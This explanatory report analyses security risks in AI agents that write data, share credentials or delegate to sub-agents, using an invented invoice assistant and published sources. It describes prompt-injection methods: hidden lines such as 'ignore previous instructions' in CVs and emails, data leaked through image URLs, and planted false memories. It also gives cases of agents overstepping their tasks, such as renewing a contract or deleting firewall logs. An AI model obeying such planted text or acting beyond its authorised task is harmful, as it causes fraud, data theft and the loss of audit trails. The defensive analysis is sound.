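# Security risks of AI agents that write data, share credentials or delegate to other agents, compared with read-only agents

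## What agents can be allowed to do, and with whose authority

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling software tools in a loop. The tools might search a mailbox, query a database, edit a customer's record or send a payment. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that make decisions and act "with limited human supervision" to achieve complex goals.

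A read-only agent only fetches and summarises information, but it can still leak what it reads or mislead the person who relies on it. Other agents have write access, which lets them change things outside the conversation by editing or deleting records, sending messages, running code or moving money. An agent may also act under a credential (a password, key or token) that other people or agents use, and it may delegate part of its work to another agent. Each of these permissions affects what can go wrong and how easily people can trace and undo the damage.

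### How a tool call works

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox on its own. In an invented example, a company gives one of its employees an invoice assistant. Version 1 reads that employee's inbox and summarises the invoices in it.

The company's developers first write a list of tools: one that searches the inbox, say, and one that opens a message. For each tool they supply a name, a description and the form that its inputs must take. From there the work runs in a loop, with five steps in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the AI company's documentation for its Claude models:

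1. The surrounding software sends the model the list of tools along with the employee's request, for instance to find the invoices due this week.
2. The model responds with a structured request that names the search tool and gives the search terms.
3. The software runs the search and packages what it finds as a "tool result".
4. The software sends the whole conversation to the model again, now with the result at the end.
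5. If the model asks for another tool, perhaps to open one of the messages, the software repeats the cycle. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or stops for some other reason, such as a length limit.

The model writes a request and ordinary software carries it out, so the model never accesses the mailbox directly. Engineers call this software a harness, the term used in OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers.

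In the simplest arrangement, the harness also holds the credential that the mail server checks. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It requires that the model have no access to credentials, because an attacker could manipulate the model into disclosing them. This rule protects the password but not the account, because the harness will still use the password for whatever the model requests unless another check stops it.

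Many developers connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a supplier run a "server" that any compatible agent can call. Users often combine tools from several servers in one session. A tool may itself be another agent, with its own model and loop.

### How a document can work as an instruction

At step 4 the model receives the developers' instructions, the employee's request and the contents of any emails the search found as one stream of text. Developers label the parts, but the labels are in the same stream. Some programming interfaces give tool results a special role, while Claude's places them inside the ordinary user and assistant messages, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be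 worse)* that a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. The model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far.

Prompt injection exploits this. Someone plants text in material that an agent will read, and the agent obeys it as an instruction. In David C's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. Similarly, a stranger could send an email with a hidden line telling version 1 of the invoice assistant to leave one overdue invoice out of its summary.

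*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which hostile text arrives in external content, such as an email or a web page. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system. The indirect kind matters more for an agent that handles mail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent is supposed to read its inbox, which is also a source of hostile instructions.

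Mixing commands with data is an old security flaw. The telephone network once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how AT&T fixed this by redesigning the switch and moving control signals to a separate channel, a system that became standard in the 1980s. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, for example, a field on a web page. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which stop the database from treating the typed text as a command.

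Language models have no equivalent of the second channel. Developers can train a model to favour real instructions over text that only looks like instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan for known tricks. David C expects such measures to make injection harder but thinks there is a good chance that none will ever prevent it completely. His judgement is based on how the models work, and only measurement can show how often attacks succeed. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts "confused deputy", an older security term for a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf.

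### Reading and writing

Version 2 of the invoice assistant also edits supplier records and schedules payments. The loop is unchanged, but the developers have added two tools, so the model's request at step 2 can now contain a supplier's name and a new bank account number. An attacker who could distort a summary in version 1 by hiding a line in an email can now use that line to request a payment. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang make the general point that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot may be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

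The line between reading and writing is blurry. A tool that fetches a web page can also send data to whoever runs the site, through the address it requests. An outbound channel is any such route by which data can leave the agent's environment. Writing also covers a wide range of actions, from adding a note to erasing a ledger.

MCP has four optional yes-or-no labels for describing a tool. A supplier can use them to state whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive or only additive, whether an agent can safely repeat the same call, and whether the tool deals with outside parties (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool without labels is treated by default as one that makes destructive changes, is unsafe to call again and deals with outside parties.

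However, the labels are only hints and do not enforce anything. A supplier can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. A label on one tool also cannot describe the risk of combining it with others, since whether an email search is dangerous depends on what else the agent can do in that session. OpenAI adds that a connector that only reads today may gain a write action in its next update. Calling an agent read-only therefore guarantees little unless the mail server would refuse to make a change, which depends on the agent's credential.

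### Credentials, tokens and scopes

A credential is whatever a system accepts as proof of who is asking and what they may do. Passwords suit agents badly because a password usually gives access to everything its owner can reach. The common alternative is OAuth, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes as a way to give an application limited access to a service on someone's behalf.

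IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021) uses the stock example of a person who wants a printing service to fetch their photos from a photo-sharing site. The person logs in with a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. The printing service receives an access token instead of the password. The token is a string that represents certain permissions and usually expires. A credential's scope is the set of actions and data it permits. Version 1 of the invoice assistant needs a token whose scope is reading one mailbox. A mail server that checks the scope will refuse to delete anything, even if the model sends a delete request. Version 2 also needs write scope on the supplier database and the payment system.

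Checking a credential involves both authentication, which establishes who is asking, and authorization, which determines whether they may do this particular thing. Surapani and colleagues stress that an agent can authenticate with a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. For example, a payment system may confirm that a request comes from the invoice assistant and still have to check whether the assistant may pay this supplier this amount.

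Even when both questions are answered correctly, an agent can act outside its job. OpenAI's guide describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's permissions, but the renewal is a new contract, and nobody gave the agent the job of signing contracts. This error involves no attacker, and a scope that lists approved vendors and amounts would allow it.

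Version 3 does the same work as version 2, but uses a finance account shared with 40 staff and three other agents. This is a shared credential, which means either one credential used by several people or agents, or a person's own credential used by an agent. In versions 1 and 2 the assistant has its own tokens, and under the scheme of Kasselman and colleagues each token identifies the agent in one field and the person it acts for in another. In version 3 the payment system receives only the name "finance". The account must also have every permission that any of its 44 users needs.

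OpenAI advises companies to avoid giving agents shared or long-lived credentials. Kasselman and colleagues reject static API keys, which are fixed strings that programs use much like passwords. These keys tend to last a long time, are hard to replace and do not identify who is using them. Their advice is not yet a standard. An IETF working group has adopted their draft and replaced it with a successor, which is still a draft.

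### Delegation

In version 4, the invoice assistant passes payments to a separate payment agent instead of scheduling them itself. The assistant is now an orchestrator, an agent that divides up a task, and the payment agent is a sub-agent, which receives part of the task. The delegation chain has two hops, from the employee to the assistant and from the assistant to the payment agent. The payment agent runs its own loop, and its model receives the assistant's instructions as text, just as the assistant's model receives emails.

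*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues from January 2020, distinguishes two ways the payment agent can get authority to act for the employee. Under impersonation, the agent receives a token that identifies the employee, and the payment system cannot tell the agent from the employee. Under delegation in the strict sense, the agent keeps its own identity and the token identifies both parties. The token can also record earlier hops in the delegation chain.

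The standard by Jones and colleagues lets a service trade the token it received for one with a smaller scope before calling the next service, but does not require it. Security engineers would like a rule, called narrowing or attenuation, that no service may pass on more authority than it received. The standard also does not tie the new token closely to the old one, so cancelling the employee's original token may not cancel the payment agent's.

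### What there is to protect

Security specialists sort harms by three goals, which NIST's *security objective* glossary entry lists as confidentiality, integrity and availability. *CIA Triad*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), defines these goals in terms that apply to the invoice assistant. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those with a right to it, so a supplier's prices should not end up with a competitor. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys information, such as a supplier's bank details. It also includes authenticity and non-repudiation, the assurance that whoever took an action cannot later deny it, which is hard to give when a finance account has 44 users. Availability means that people can get and use information when they need it, including on the day payments are due.

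How far a failure can spread depends on the agent's reach, meaning everything that a hijacked or mistaken agent could affect with the permissions it holds. OpenAI separates this from the harm that remains possible once controls are in place. If a person must approve every payment, for example, the assistant can prepare a bad one without completing it. The reach of the four versions, before any such control, looks like this:

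| Version | What the assistant does | Credential | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (read-only) | Reads one employee's inbox and summarises invoices | Its own token, for reading one mailbox | The employee's mail, and what the employee believes about it |
| 2 (writing) | Also edits supplier records and schedules payments | Its own tokens, with write scope | The above, plus supplier records and payments |
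| 3 (shared credential) | The same work as version 2 | A finance account in use by 40 staff and three other agents | Anything the finance account can do |
| 4 (delegating) | Passes payments to a separate payment agent | Depends on what the assistant hands on | The assistant's own reach, plus whatever the payment agent's permissions add |

Several kinds of evidence help show how much riskier agents are when they can write data, share credentials or delegate to other agents. Theory can show that a harm is possible, or that a given check cannot prevent it, but not how often the harm occurs. Experiments can measure how often agents make mistakes unprompted, or the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. These figures hold for the models and attacks tested and may not carry over to others. When researchers find a flaw in a product on the market,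 they show that the weakness exists outside the laboratory, though perhaps nobody has used it. Incidents show whether real harm has occurred, but they are a poor guide to how often, because victims do not report everything and may not notice. Counts and surveys indicate how many organisations run agents with write access or shared credentials. Tests of safeguards measure how much harm a particular limit prevents and how much it reduces the useful work agents can do.

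## Theory: why writing adds risks that reading does not have

The theoretical argument starts by assuming that a prompt injection has succeeded. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a check correctly denies access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. If a line hidden in an email controls what the invoice assistant requests, the possible damage depends on which requests the harness will carry out.

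### What a hijacked reader can do

To steal supplier prices through version 1 of the assistant, an attacker needs the assistant to read them and also a way to get them out, because the summary goes only to the employee.

The programmer Simon Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three blocks this kind of theft. Version 1 has the first two by design, since the inbox contains both the company's private mail and whatever strangers send, so its protection against theft depends on having no outbound channel.

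Such channels are easy to overlook. If the window that shows the summary also displays images, the hidden line can tell the model to include an image from the attacker's server, with a supplier's price written into the image's address. When the window requests the image, the server receives the price. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) lists several products that leaked data this way. Link previews can also leak data, because some chat programs contact a website as soon as a link to it appears. Because of EchoLeak, a flaw found in 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot could leak private data while only answering questions.

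Even with every channel closed, an attacker can change what the employee believes. The summary might give a false due date or a fraudster's phone number. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses the term "judgment integrity" for an agent's ability to reach the same assessment when someone adds irrelevant text to its material. For example, self-promotion inserted into a scientific paper should not improve a reviewing agent's verdict. An injection can also stop a read-only agent from working. Rehberger describes an email that made Copilot refuse to summarise it.

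A hijacked read-only agent can therefore damage the integrity and availability of its own answers. But it cannot change the emails, so an employee who opens the inbox can still find an invoice that the summary left out. A false summary also does harm only if somebody acts on it.

### What write access adds

In version 2, the same hidden line can make the assistant replace a supplier's bank details, which is an attack on integrity, or delete the supplier's record, which is an attack on availability. The attack works without anyone first believing a summary, and the attacker needs no outbound channel or private data. Purdue's *Integrity*, a set of university lecture slides, explains that a program must read a secret to leak it but can put bad data into a system without reading anything. Closing every outbound channel therefore keeps the company's prices from leaking, but it doesn't stop an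 attacker from changing or deleting supplier records.

The effects of a write also outlast the session. When version 1 finishes, the injected line has no further effect unless the assistant reads that email again. The false bank details from version 2 stay in the database. A month later, another employee may open the record, see no sign that the account number came from a stranger's email, and pay the attacker. The number looks more trustworthy in the database than it did in the inbox because staff rely on the database.

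McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, *Inside the lethal trifecta*, grades injections by how far they can spread. The mildest ends with the session. Others survive in an agent's memory, pass to another agent in a message, or reach any agent that reads the same database. The article compares this to stored cross-site scripting, an older attack in which someone submits code through a web form and the code runs later, when another person views the page.

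Ordinary mistakes can also spread when an agent can write data. If a read-only agent misreads an invoice for £1,500 as £15,000, one summary is wrong. An agent with write access might enter the wrong amount in the accounts, where other people and programs will use it.

### Separate rules for secrecy and integrity

Computer scientists working for the US military found in the 1970s that protecting secrets and protecting data from tampering require different rules. The model of Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula deals with secrecy. It gives every program and every file a secrecy level, and has two main rules:

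- A program may read a file only if the file's level is no higher than its own.
- A program may write to a file only if the file's level is no lower than its own.

The second rule is needed because, as Bell (1974) explains in *Secure Computer Systems*, a program with access to a secret file might copy its contents into a less secret one, whose label would then be wrong. Under both rules, information can move only to places at least as secret as where it came from. Bell allowed exceptions for programs shown to be trustworthy. It would be hard to show this for a language model, since, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, nobody can prove that it will always enforce a policy correctly.

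Kenneth Biba developed the matching rules for integrity in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). His example is a database of transport routes. Many ordinary programs need to read it, so it cannot be very secret, but hardly anyone should be able to change it, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. A single level therefore cannot set both who may read the database and who may change it.

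Biba therefore gave programs and files a separate integrity level, which is higher when tampering would do more damage. In one of his policies, the low-water mark, a program loses integrity when it reads something less reliable than itself. If *I*(*s*) is the level of program *s* and *I*(*o*) is the level of file *o*, the rules are:

- After *s* reads *o*, the program's new level is the smaller of *I*(*s*) and *I*(*o*).
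- *s* may change *o* only if *I*(*o*) ≤ *I*(*s*).

To apply both models to version 2, let the stranger's email have level 0 for secrecy and for integrity, and let the supplier database have level 1 for both. The assistant starts at level 1 for both. The two sets of rules then give opposite answers:

| Attempted action | Secrecy rules | Integrity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a bank account number from a stranger's email into the supplier database | Allow: the data moves to a more secret place | Forbid: reading the email lowered the assistant to level 0 |
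| Copy supplier prices from the database into an email to a competitor | Forbid: the data moves to a less secret place | Allow: the outgoing email has level 0, so any program may write it |

Biba also proved that a chain of reads and writes cannot raise the integrity of data. A program that reads a level 0 email drops to level 0 and can then change only level 0 files. Any program that reads one of those files also drops to level 0. Under these rules, the false account number could not have become a trusted record.

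Recent agent designs use separate checks for the two goals. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) has one check that allows a consequential action only if the decision and all its details rest on trusted sources, and another that lets data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) applies these checks to tools that act or send data out, and allows all other tool calls without restriction.

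The integrity rules are very restrictive. MITRE's report acknowledges that a program can lose access to files it needs by reading less trusted data, and that the only remedy is to restart it. This would happen constantly to the invoice assistant. Invoices come from outsiders, so the assistant would lose the right to schedule the payment as soon as it opened the first one.

A practical system has to make exceptions. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses monitors that withdraw some tools after an agent reads untrusted content and restore them in a fresh session or after trusted input. A monitor may also check payments against a list of allowed payees. This would block a payment to an attacker's new account but not an inflated payment to a genuine supplier.

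Biba's rules also do not cover a program's own faults, which he left to software verification. An agent that reads only trusted material can still pay the wrong supplier without breaking any of the rules.

### The Rule of Two

Willison's three ingredients describe only data theft, but one of his own examples also includes a harmful write. In it, an email tells an assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages to an attacker and then delete them from the inbox. The deletion would do damage even if nothing left the mailbox.

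Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the company published on 31 October, brings writing into the same framework. It borrows its form from a rule for the Chromium browser project. As Willison (2025) explains in *Chromium Docs*, programmers there may combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Under Meta's version, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

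- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

The rule is meant to apply until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent's actions must be subject to human approval or another reliable check.

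Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary Email-Bot that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message contains instructions to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The developers could remove property A by letting the bot process mail only from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment with no real data. They could instead restrict C by letting the bot write only to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft.

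Version 2 of the invoice assistant has all three properties. Without A it could not handle a new supplier's invoice, and without B it could not reach the payment system, so the realistic choice is to have someone approve its payments. Version 1 has A and B, and it also has C if its summaries can load images from any address, since Meta counts web requests to arbitrary addresses under C in another example. The rule would therefore treat a reader that might leak a price the same way as a writer that might empty a bank account. It identifies agents that need a further check but does not rank them by the harm they could do.

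Willison welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) but soon objected that Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe", including A with C. He argued that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B can write freely only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a sealed test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

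Suppose an agent takes invoices from a public upload form and schedules payments, but cannot read the inbox or any other private record. A hostile invoice could still make it send money to a criminal. The objection was right about the label "safe", but Meta's rule does cover this case. Under its wording, the payment system is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision.

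Developers could still misapply the rule. Meta's diagram explains B with examples such as private user data, company secrets and source code, which people mostly want to keep confidential. A developer using that list might decide that B does not cover Biba's route database, because almost anyone may read it. The rule gives the right answer only if developers also judge a system's sensitivity by the damage that a change could do.

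The wording is less clear about an agent's own memory. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), mbgsec's commentary on Meta's post, asks whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state, and calls this crucial for agents that keep notes between sessions. If an injection can plant a note, the note remains when a new session starts. *ClawMMU* (2026) adapts Biba's low-water mark to this problem by giving each new memory the lowest authority of anything that went into it.

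Meta also says that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions or false information in an answer. Human approval can fail too, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### Counting sources and tools

Write access multiplies the routes from hostile text to a harmful action. Suppose the invoice assistant reads three kinds of outside material: emails, attachments and documents that suppliers upload to a portal. Version 1 has one outbound channel, loading images. Each source could carry an instruction to use that channel, which makes 3 × 1 = 3 pairs of source and channel.

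Version 2 adds six write tools, which create, edit and delete supplier records and schedule, change and cancel payments. There are now seven ways to do harm, and pairing each with the three sources gives 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. A fourth source would add one pair to version 1 but seven to version 2. The count is useful to testers, who have to check whether each source can trigger each tool.

The count does not measure damage, however. If the developers removed every write tool except the one that schedules payments, the count would fall from 21 to 6, but an attacker could still steal money. If they instead replaced all six write tools with a single tool that runs any command on the supplier and payment databases, the count would also be 6, but the assistant could probably do more than before.

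One email that takes control of the model may give the attacker all seven at once, so the 21 pairs are not separate chances of an attack. Estimating the damage would require the probability that an attacker can trigger each harmful action and the loss that would follow, including how much the company could recover.

### What people can undo

Reading is not always safer than writing. Once a competitor has seen a supplier's prices, the company cannot undo the disclosure. It can replace a leaked password, but this only prevents further use. A false summary, by contrast, may do no lasting harm if the employee checks the invoice before acting.

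Writes vary more than reads in how fully they can be undone. If an agent enters the wrong bank details for a supplier and the database keeps old versions, an administrator can restore the correct details once somebody notices. If there is only a nightly backup, restoring the whole database would also erase the day's legitimate changes. Neither method recovers money already paid to the wrong account. The harm from a bad write, whether it results from an attack or an honest mistake by the agent, therefore depends partly on how long it goes unnoticed and what other people and programs do with the data in the meantime.

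McKerchar recommends human approval for irreversible operations, such as deploying code, changing firewall rules and sending emails. An engineer can restore an old firewall rule in seconds, but an intruder may already have got in. McKerchar also warns that people who have to approve too many requests stop examining them. He would let agents carry out safe, frequent actions automatically and save human attention for rare, irreversible ones.

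### When reading changes something

Some operations that look like reading also change data. On some websites, opening a link from an email confirms a subscription or cancels an order. Even a lookup that changes no data can cost money if a prompt injection makes the agent repeat it. Rehberger tested such a loop on ChatGPT and found that OpenAI had limited it to ten calls.

An agent asked only to read may also save something. Rehberger found that websites, documents and images could make ChatGPT store false memories about its user, because OpenAI did not require the user to confirm them. Instructions planted this way could affect later conversations. In one attack, they made ChatGPT keep sending the user's conversations to an outside server.

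In other cases, the task only involves reading, but the agent has tools that can write. When a user of the ChatGPT plugin Chat with Code asked about a web page, hidden instructions on the page could make the user's private code repositories public. The attack used a write to break confidentiality. OpenAI removed the plugin.

The permissions an agent should have can also change from one request to the next. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who asks a browser agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site where programmers manage their work, and then to summarise the same issue. Only the first request requires write access, and only to one comment box. If the agent uses the user's logged-in browser for both tasks, it can still post comments while summarising. Starting the second task with an empty context and new permissions would be safer, but the agent would lose what it had learned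 from the first.

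## Theory: how shared credentials and delegation misplace authority

Write access determines what an agent can change. Security also depends on whose authority the agent uses to make the change, because an agent with valid permissions can do harm by using them for the wrong person. Programmers encountered this problem in ordinary software decades before language models.

### A compiler with two sources of authority

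Around 1977, Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost its billing records because of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. Norm Hardy tells the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), with some inessential details changed. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file where it would write debugging output.

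Tymshare's engineers also wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used. They made the compiler record these in another file in SYSX and gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing file. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX.

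Hardy could not blame any line of code. The compiler's debugging-output code was correct when it was written and became unsafe only when the engineers added the licence. Blocking every file name in SYSX would have been a poor fix because some people had legitimate access to that directory, and blocking only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed.

The compiler was a confused deputy because its authority came from two sources. It needed the user's authority for the debugging output and its own licence for the statistics, but it had no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two, and things other than files also needed protection.

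Hardy concluded that systems should use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A user without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write output there, and the compiler would use its own capability only for the statistics.

Most agents work more like the original compiler. The invoice assistant identifies a supplier by putting a name or number in a tool request, and the harness supplies the credential separately. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorization and found no framework that applies the capability approach all the way from the user to the final tool.

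### When the user lacks permission

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal definition for language-model agents. Let *R* be the set of all permissions in a system, so that the pair (employee, inbox) is in *R* if the employee may use the inbox. An agent acting for a user is a confused deputy if it accesses a resource under these conditions:

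- (user, resource) ∉ *R*, meaning that the user may not access the resource.
- (agent, resource) ∈ *R*, meaning that the agent may.

In one example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, because it also carries out administrative tasks. The agent runs the query with its own permissions and shows the employee the result. If it used the employee's permissions, the database would refuse the query.

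A read-only agent like this one can also be a confused deputy, but with write access, the same mistake can destroy data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from allied countries, describes an agent that installs security patches and can write to files across a company's devices. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting records that the company might need to investigate an attack.

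The formal definition is slightly too broad. It also covers the legitimate record-keeping of Tymshare's compiler, because the compiler could write to the statistics file and ordinary users could not. An agent may also need to add entries to an audit log that its user must not edit. A rule that agents may use only their users' permissions would therefore need exceptions for work that an agent does for the company. The system would then have to distinguish that work from work done for the user, which Tymshare's compiler could not do.

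### When planted text borrows the authority

In a prompt injection, someone other than the user wants the harmful action. Suppose a stranger sends an email instructing version 2 of the invoice assistant to pay a new account. The employee knows nothing about it but has permission to schedule payments, so comparing the employee's permissions with the assistant's would reveal no problem.

Siu and colleagues therefore define indirect prompt injection separately. It occurs when an agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The definition needs both conditions because people often ask agents to follow outside text. A recipe website's instruction to bake at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated source, but following it serves a user who asked for help with dinner.

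Surapani and colleagues instead treat injection as a variant of the confused deputy, because a stranger gets to use the user's authority. Either classification is reasonable, but the two cases need different checks. The salary request came from a genuine user, so tracing each instruction to its source would not stop it, but checking the user's permissions would. The stranger's payment would pass that permissions check, though tracing could stop it.

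Some cases are hard to classify. Siu and colleagues imagine a recipe page that tells a shopping agent which payment card to use. They call this a violation even though the purchase serves the user's task, because only the user should choose the card. But under their final formula, an outside instruction is acceptable whenever the action serves the task, so the purchase would be allowed. A convincing invoice with a fraudster's bank details is similarly hard to classify, because the employee did ask the assistant to pay invoices.

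### What a shared credential changes

Version 3 of the invoice assistant shares a finance account with 40 staff and three other agents. Companies may accept such arrangements for convenience. In another of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction".

Suppose, with invented figures, that the employee may edit 200 supplier records and the finance account may edit 5,000. In version 2, the company could limit the assistant's own token to the employee's 200 records. In version 3, the assistant can edit all 5,000, which is 25 times as many. These include 4,800 records that the employee may not edit. If the employee asks the assistant to change one of those, both conditions for a confused deputy hold.

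The extra access also makes honest mistakes worse. The employee might ask the assistant to change the address of "Smith Ltd" when the database contains two companies with that name and only one is among the employee's 200. If the assistant picks the other one, the database rejects the change in version 2 but accepts it in version 3.

The factor of 25 measures only how far damage could spread. A planted email is no more likely to fool the assistant in version 3 than in version 2. But sharing the account gives attackers more ways into it, because they can reach all 5,000 records by hijacking any one of the four agents that use it, or by stealing the password or key from anywhere a user or agent keeps it.

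Sharing the account also makes the logs less useful. If a supplier's bank details change, the database records only that "finance" changed them, which could mean the assistant or any of the account's 43 other users. Investigators could look for a matching request in each agent's own records, if the company keeps them, but this would not identify which member of staff made a change by hand.

A misleading log can delay the discovery of an attack. In the procurement scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments with the agent's permissions. The audit logs look legitimate because they show a trusted agent doing permitted work. Unusual behaviour would probably be even harder to notice in a shared account, because the normal activity of 44 users varies more than that of one agent.

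Giving the agent its own credential solves only part of this problem. The log could then correctly name the invoice assistant without showing that a stranger's email prompted the change. An agent may also serve several people. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that a company must record who requested each task to trace the agent's actions to a responsible person.

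Finally, a shared credential is hard to revoke. If the company suspects that someone has hijacked the assistant, it can disable the finance account, but this locks out all 44 users. If it leaves the account active, any attacker can keep using it. In version 2, the company could revoke only the assistant's tokens, and everyone else could keep working.

An agent that uses its user's own login is a milder case. It cannot do anything that the user may not do, so it does not meet the formal definition of a confused deputy. It does get all the user's permissions, including those that the task does not require. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, notes that systems often log an agent's actions as if the user had taken them. With the same invented figures, the three arrangements compare as follows:

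| | Assistant's own token | Employee's login | Finance account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier records the assistant can edit | Up to 200 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Name in the log | The assistant, and the employee it acts for | The employee | "Finance" |
| Possible actors behind an entry | 1 | 2 | 44 |
| Who loses access if the company cancels it | The assistant | The employee and the assistant | All 44 users |

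Agents that work for a whole team are harder to fit into this scheme. An agent in a group chat may answer people with different permissions, and South found no popular protocol that supports this. If the agent looks up a salary for a manager, everyone in the chat can read the answer. South recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output. In a group chat, the agent would have only the permissions that every member has.

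### Five layers of authority

Delegation adds more places where authority can go wrong. Surapani and colleagues divide the parties into five layers, which apply to version 4 of the invoice assistant like this:

| Layer | Party | In version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | User | The employee who asks for the work |
| 1 | Operator | The company, which sets policy, chooses the tools and issues credentials |
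| 2 | Orchestrator | The invoice assistant |
| 3 | Sub-agent | The payment agent |
| 4 | Tool | The inbox, the supplier database and the payment system |

Authority should pass down from the user through the layers, within limits that the operator sets, since a user may ask for something that company policy forbids. Text also travels up, from tools such as the inbox to the agents.

Surapani and colleagues use the layers to trace how a request to read could end in a payment:

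1. A user authorizes an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains a stranger's text.
3. The text asks for an action, such as forwarding data or making a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and carries out the request.
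6. The payment service can confirm which agent called it, but it cannot tell that a stranger's text caused the call or that the user authorized only reading.

This hypothetical example shows why the boundary between reading and writing is weaker in a system that delegates. In version 1, the path would stop at step 3 because the assistant cannot make a payment. In version 4, the assistant still has no payment tool, but it can make payments by asking an agent that has one. A security review that looked only at the assistant's own tools would miss this danger.

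### What can go wrong at a handover

At step 4, the limits on the task can disappear. An orchestrator usually summarises a request before passing part of it on, and the summary may omit "read only" or the user's name. If those limits existed only in the text of the request, they no longer apply.

Handovers between agents can lose information even when no one is attacking the system. Reid and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a short written request to a booking agent, which assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with fields for the departure airport and cabin class would have exposed the missing details, and the booking agent could have asked for them.

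The payment agent in the six-step path also makes a mistake by treating a request as approved because a trusted agent sent it. Reid and colleagues call this a confused deputy problem, where one agent asks another to do something that only the second has permission to do. They think language models are especially prone to it because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt.

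Secure logins between agents do not solve this, because they establish who sent a message but not whether the employee wanted the payment. The formal definition also does not settle who is responsible for checking. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers one agent acting for one user and does not specify how authority should transfer when that agent gives a subtask to another.

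Checking becomes harder when the agents belong to different companies. In *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that such agents may share no identity provider, authorization policy or audit system. One company's agent may still treat the output of another's as an instruction or as grounds for a payment.

### Authority that lasts too long

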